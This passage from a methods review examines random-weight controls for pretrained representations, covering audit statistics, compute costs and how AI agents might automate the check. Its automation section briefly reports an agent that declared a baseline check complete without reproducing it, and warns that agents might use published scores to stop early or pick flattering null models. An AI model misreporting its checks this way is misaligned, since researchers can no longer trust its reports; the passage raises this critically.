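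The control also showed that one gain did not come from pretraining. In an exploratory analysis, Jain and colleagues added features computed from Reverso's internal states to MiniRocket, a strong classifier that needs no pretraining. On new data, the improvement held only for the insect recordings, where it was about 2.6 points with 1% of the labels. The random-weight copy of Reverso gave the same improvement to within 0.1 points. Adding the same number of features computed from the raw input gave no improvement, so the benefit came from Reverso's architecture.

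Tan and colleagues removed the language model from time-series forecasters in a 2024 study and also tried randomizing its weights. Jain and colleagues report that randomizing the weights left accuracy largely unchanged.

In speech, the apparent benefit of pretraining depends on the choice of control. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured how closely the distances between vowels inside a model match their acoustic distances, in fifteen languages. The median correlation was 0.90 for pretrained speech and audio models and 0.50 for nine untrained networks with matching architectures. Ordinary spectral features, a much older kind of signal processing that involves no learning, reached 0.85. The pretrained models therefore scored 0.40 higher than the untrained networks but only about 0.05 higher than the spectral features.

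### Why these counts are not a failure rate

Pretraining wins 184 of the 312 comparisons in the table, or 59%. That percentage depends on the mix of audits, and more than half of the comparisons come from one audit of time-series models, so it is not an estimate of how often published claims hold up under the control.

Researchers often audit a claim because they already doubt it. Jeon and colleagues started after their own model did badly, and Khanna and colleagues tested small graph datasets on which earlier work had already found strong untrained baselines. Researchers who run the control on their own work may get better results. In *The Signs Were Always There*, for example, most of the claim about interpretable features survived. But researchers whose own claim fails may drop it without publishing, so published self-checks are also biased, toward claims that survive.

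The comparisons within an audit are not independent. Rahbar's 30 comparisons come from two pretrained networks, each tested at five depths for the same three properties of the same people. The 34 comparisons in Jain and colleagues' study use only one random copy of each forecasting model, so an unusually poor copy could inflate all 17 of that model's gains.

Results depend on the threshold as much as on the choice of cases. In Jeon and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, pretraining wins between five and 23 times out of 30, depending on the rule for counting a win. The study by Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim has 127 wins, but when each model is tested for significance, only one of the seven shows a clear gain. Zare's standard is stricter still because it also includes handcrafted features, shuffled labels and further training on scrambled labels, and no task met all four conditions.

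To estimate the true failure rate, a study would need a random sample of papers that claim a learned representation and a single rule for success, fixed in advance. It would also need to report how many papers it could not test because the code or weights were missing, since those papers may differ from the rest.

### Compute costs

A control for frozen features doesn't require training the network. The researcher passes the data through an untrained copy and fits the probe again. Zare ran an entire study of five EEG encoders on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Rahbar needed a GPU only to extract features and fitted every probe on a CPU, but limited the runs with several random seeds to 60 people per site to keep the computation manageable.

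As an example, suppose a researcher probes 12 layers of a model on 10,000 recordings. Each recording takes 0.1 seconds to pass through the model, and fitting the 12 probes takes three minutes. One draw of random weights then costs

10,000 × 0.1 seconds + 3 minutes ≈ 20 minutes

and 20 draws cost about six and a half hours on one machine. Five draws cost about an hour and 40 minutes. A larger model raises the bill. In a synthetic speed test by Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, the largest MOMENT model took 16 times as long as the smallest (1,354 milliseconds against 82). At that ratio, the 20 draws would take almost four days, though the researcher could run them in parallel.

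| Analysis | What each draw repeats | One draw | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on frozen features (example above) | Feature extraction and probe fitting | 20 minutes | 6.5 hours |
| Fine-tuning | A full training run on the task | At least one run | At least 20 runs |
| Sparse autoencoder | Training and scoring the autoencoder | About 12 GPU-hours, plus scoring | About 10 GPU-days, plus scoring |

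For fine-tuning, the control is a second training run that starts from random weights. Jeon and colleagues made 30 comparisons with five seeds each, which required 300 runs, half of them for the control. Trying three learning rates for every network would triple that number. *Simple Control Baselines for Evaluating Transfer Learning* recommends training the from-scratch network on the same amount of data as the pretrained one, so a study with several dataset sizes needs a new set of runs for each size.

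Of the cases with a published figure, sparse autoencoders take the most compute. Each random copy of a language model has different activations, so each needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues report that training an autoencoder on 500 million tokens takes about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. They used trained language models, but training on a random copy's activations should take about as long because the activations are the same size. For a single layer, twenty random copies would take ten days on one GPU, and five would take two and a half days. The training time may explain why they ran most settings with a single seed.

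### Automating the control

Much of the work is routine enough for a program, or for an AI agent that reads a paper's code. The checker would:

1. Run the code with the released weights and confirm that it reproduces the published score.
2. Build the same model from its configuration without loading the weights. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, the "from_config" method does this, while "from_pretrained" loads the trained weights.
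3. Confirm that the new weights differ from the trained ones and that each seed gives a different copy.
4. Run the rest of the pipeline unchanged on several copies, including the data splits, the choice of layer and the tuning of the probe.
5. Report the training increment, the spread of the untrained scores and the number of draws.

Some loading code falls back on random weights when it can't find the right file. The supposedly trained network is then untrained too, and its increment over the untrained control is close to zero. Reproducing the published score first helps catch this mistake. Rahbar's loading code instead stops with an error when a model or data file is missing.

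No tool or agent study from 2025 or 2026 seems to do all of this. The closest is by Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*. They gave the language model Claude Opus 5 a set of 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task, it wrote a baseline that could use no pretrained weights and had to run within 30 minutes without a GPU. They scored the result as

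baseline strength = (baseline score − trivial score) / (published score − trivial score)

where the trivial score comes from a rule such as always predicting the average. This has the same form as the share of a score that was there before training, with a simple model in place of the untrained network. The median strength was 95.5%, and on 12 tasks the typical baseline matched or beat the published deep learning model.

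The baselines were not always simple, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used PyTorch, a neural network library. The agent could also read the published score for most tasks, so it may have used that score to decide when to stop improving its baseline. The study tests whether a task needed the published model, not what training added to it. Still, it shows that an agent can produce a useful comparison for many papers at low cost. A random-weight control requires less invention, but the agent has to get the original code running, which may be the harder part.

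*From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) introduced a benchmark that has agents run experiments from published papers and compares their output with that of the original code. The benchmark removes all numerical results from the papers' text so that agents cannot copy them. An automated checker could take the same precaution by giving the published score only to a separate program that makes the comparison.

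Agents can also accept their own checks too easily. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, one agent declared its baseline check complete although it had not reproduced the behaviour the baselines were supposed to show. It later recognized and disclosed the problem but carried on without a valid baseline. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), the instructions for an agent's first round of experiments forbid running the baseline with several seeds. This is a sensible way to save compute when the goal is a higher score, but it rules out the repeats that a random-weight control needs, so researchers who want the control will have to ask for it explicitly.

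### Matching the null model to the claim

Choosing what to randomize is the step that needs judgment. Many null models take little effort to build, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, so a checker could easily run the wrong one. To test a claim about what a language model's layers add to its embeddings, the checker would have to keep the trained embeddings and randomize only the layers. An agent told only to "add a random baseline" could just as easily generate random vectors.

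An agent could also choose a control whose score is fixed in advance. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probes video-language models for whether they have seen enough of a video to answer a question. At the input layer, the last position holds the same token for every version of a given item, so a probe there scores exactly 0.500 whatever the model has learned. The paper uses this score to check that the code works and warns against offering it as evidence. Its harder baselines include elapsed time and simple pixel statistics, which score between 0.576 and 0.659. A checker that subtracted only 0.500 from the model's probe score would credit the model with information available from brightness and motion alone.

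Even a well-chosen null model does not test a paper's other experimental choices. Khaous and Wisniewski found that changing which vowels they compared, while keeping the number of vowels fixed, shifted the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, while the gap they were trying to measure was only 0.055. Running the same pipeline on an untrained network would not reveal this problem, because both networks would be tested on the same vowels.

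The agent could reasonably list the possible null models and the claim each would test, and a researcher could choose among them before seeing any scores. Otherwise it would be easy to pick whichever null model makes the increment look largest.
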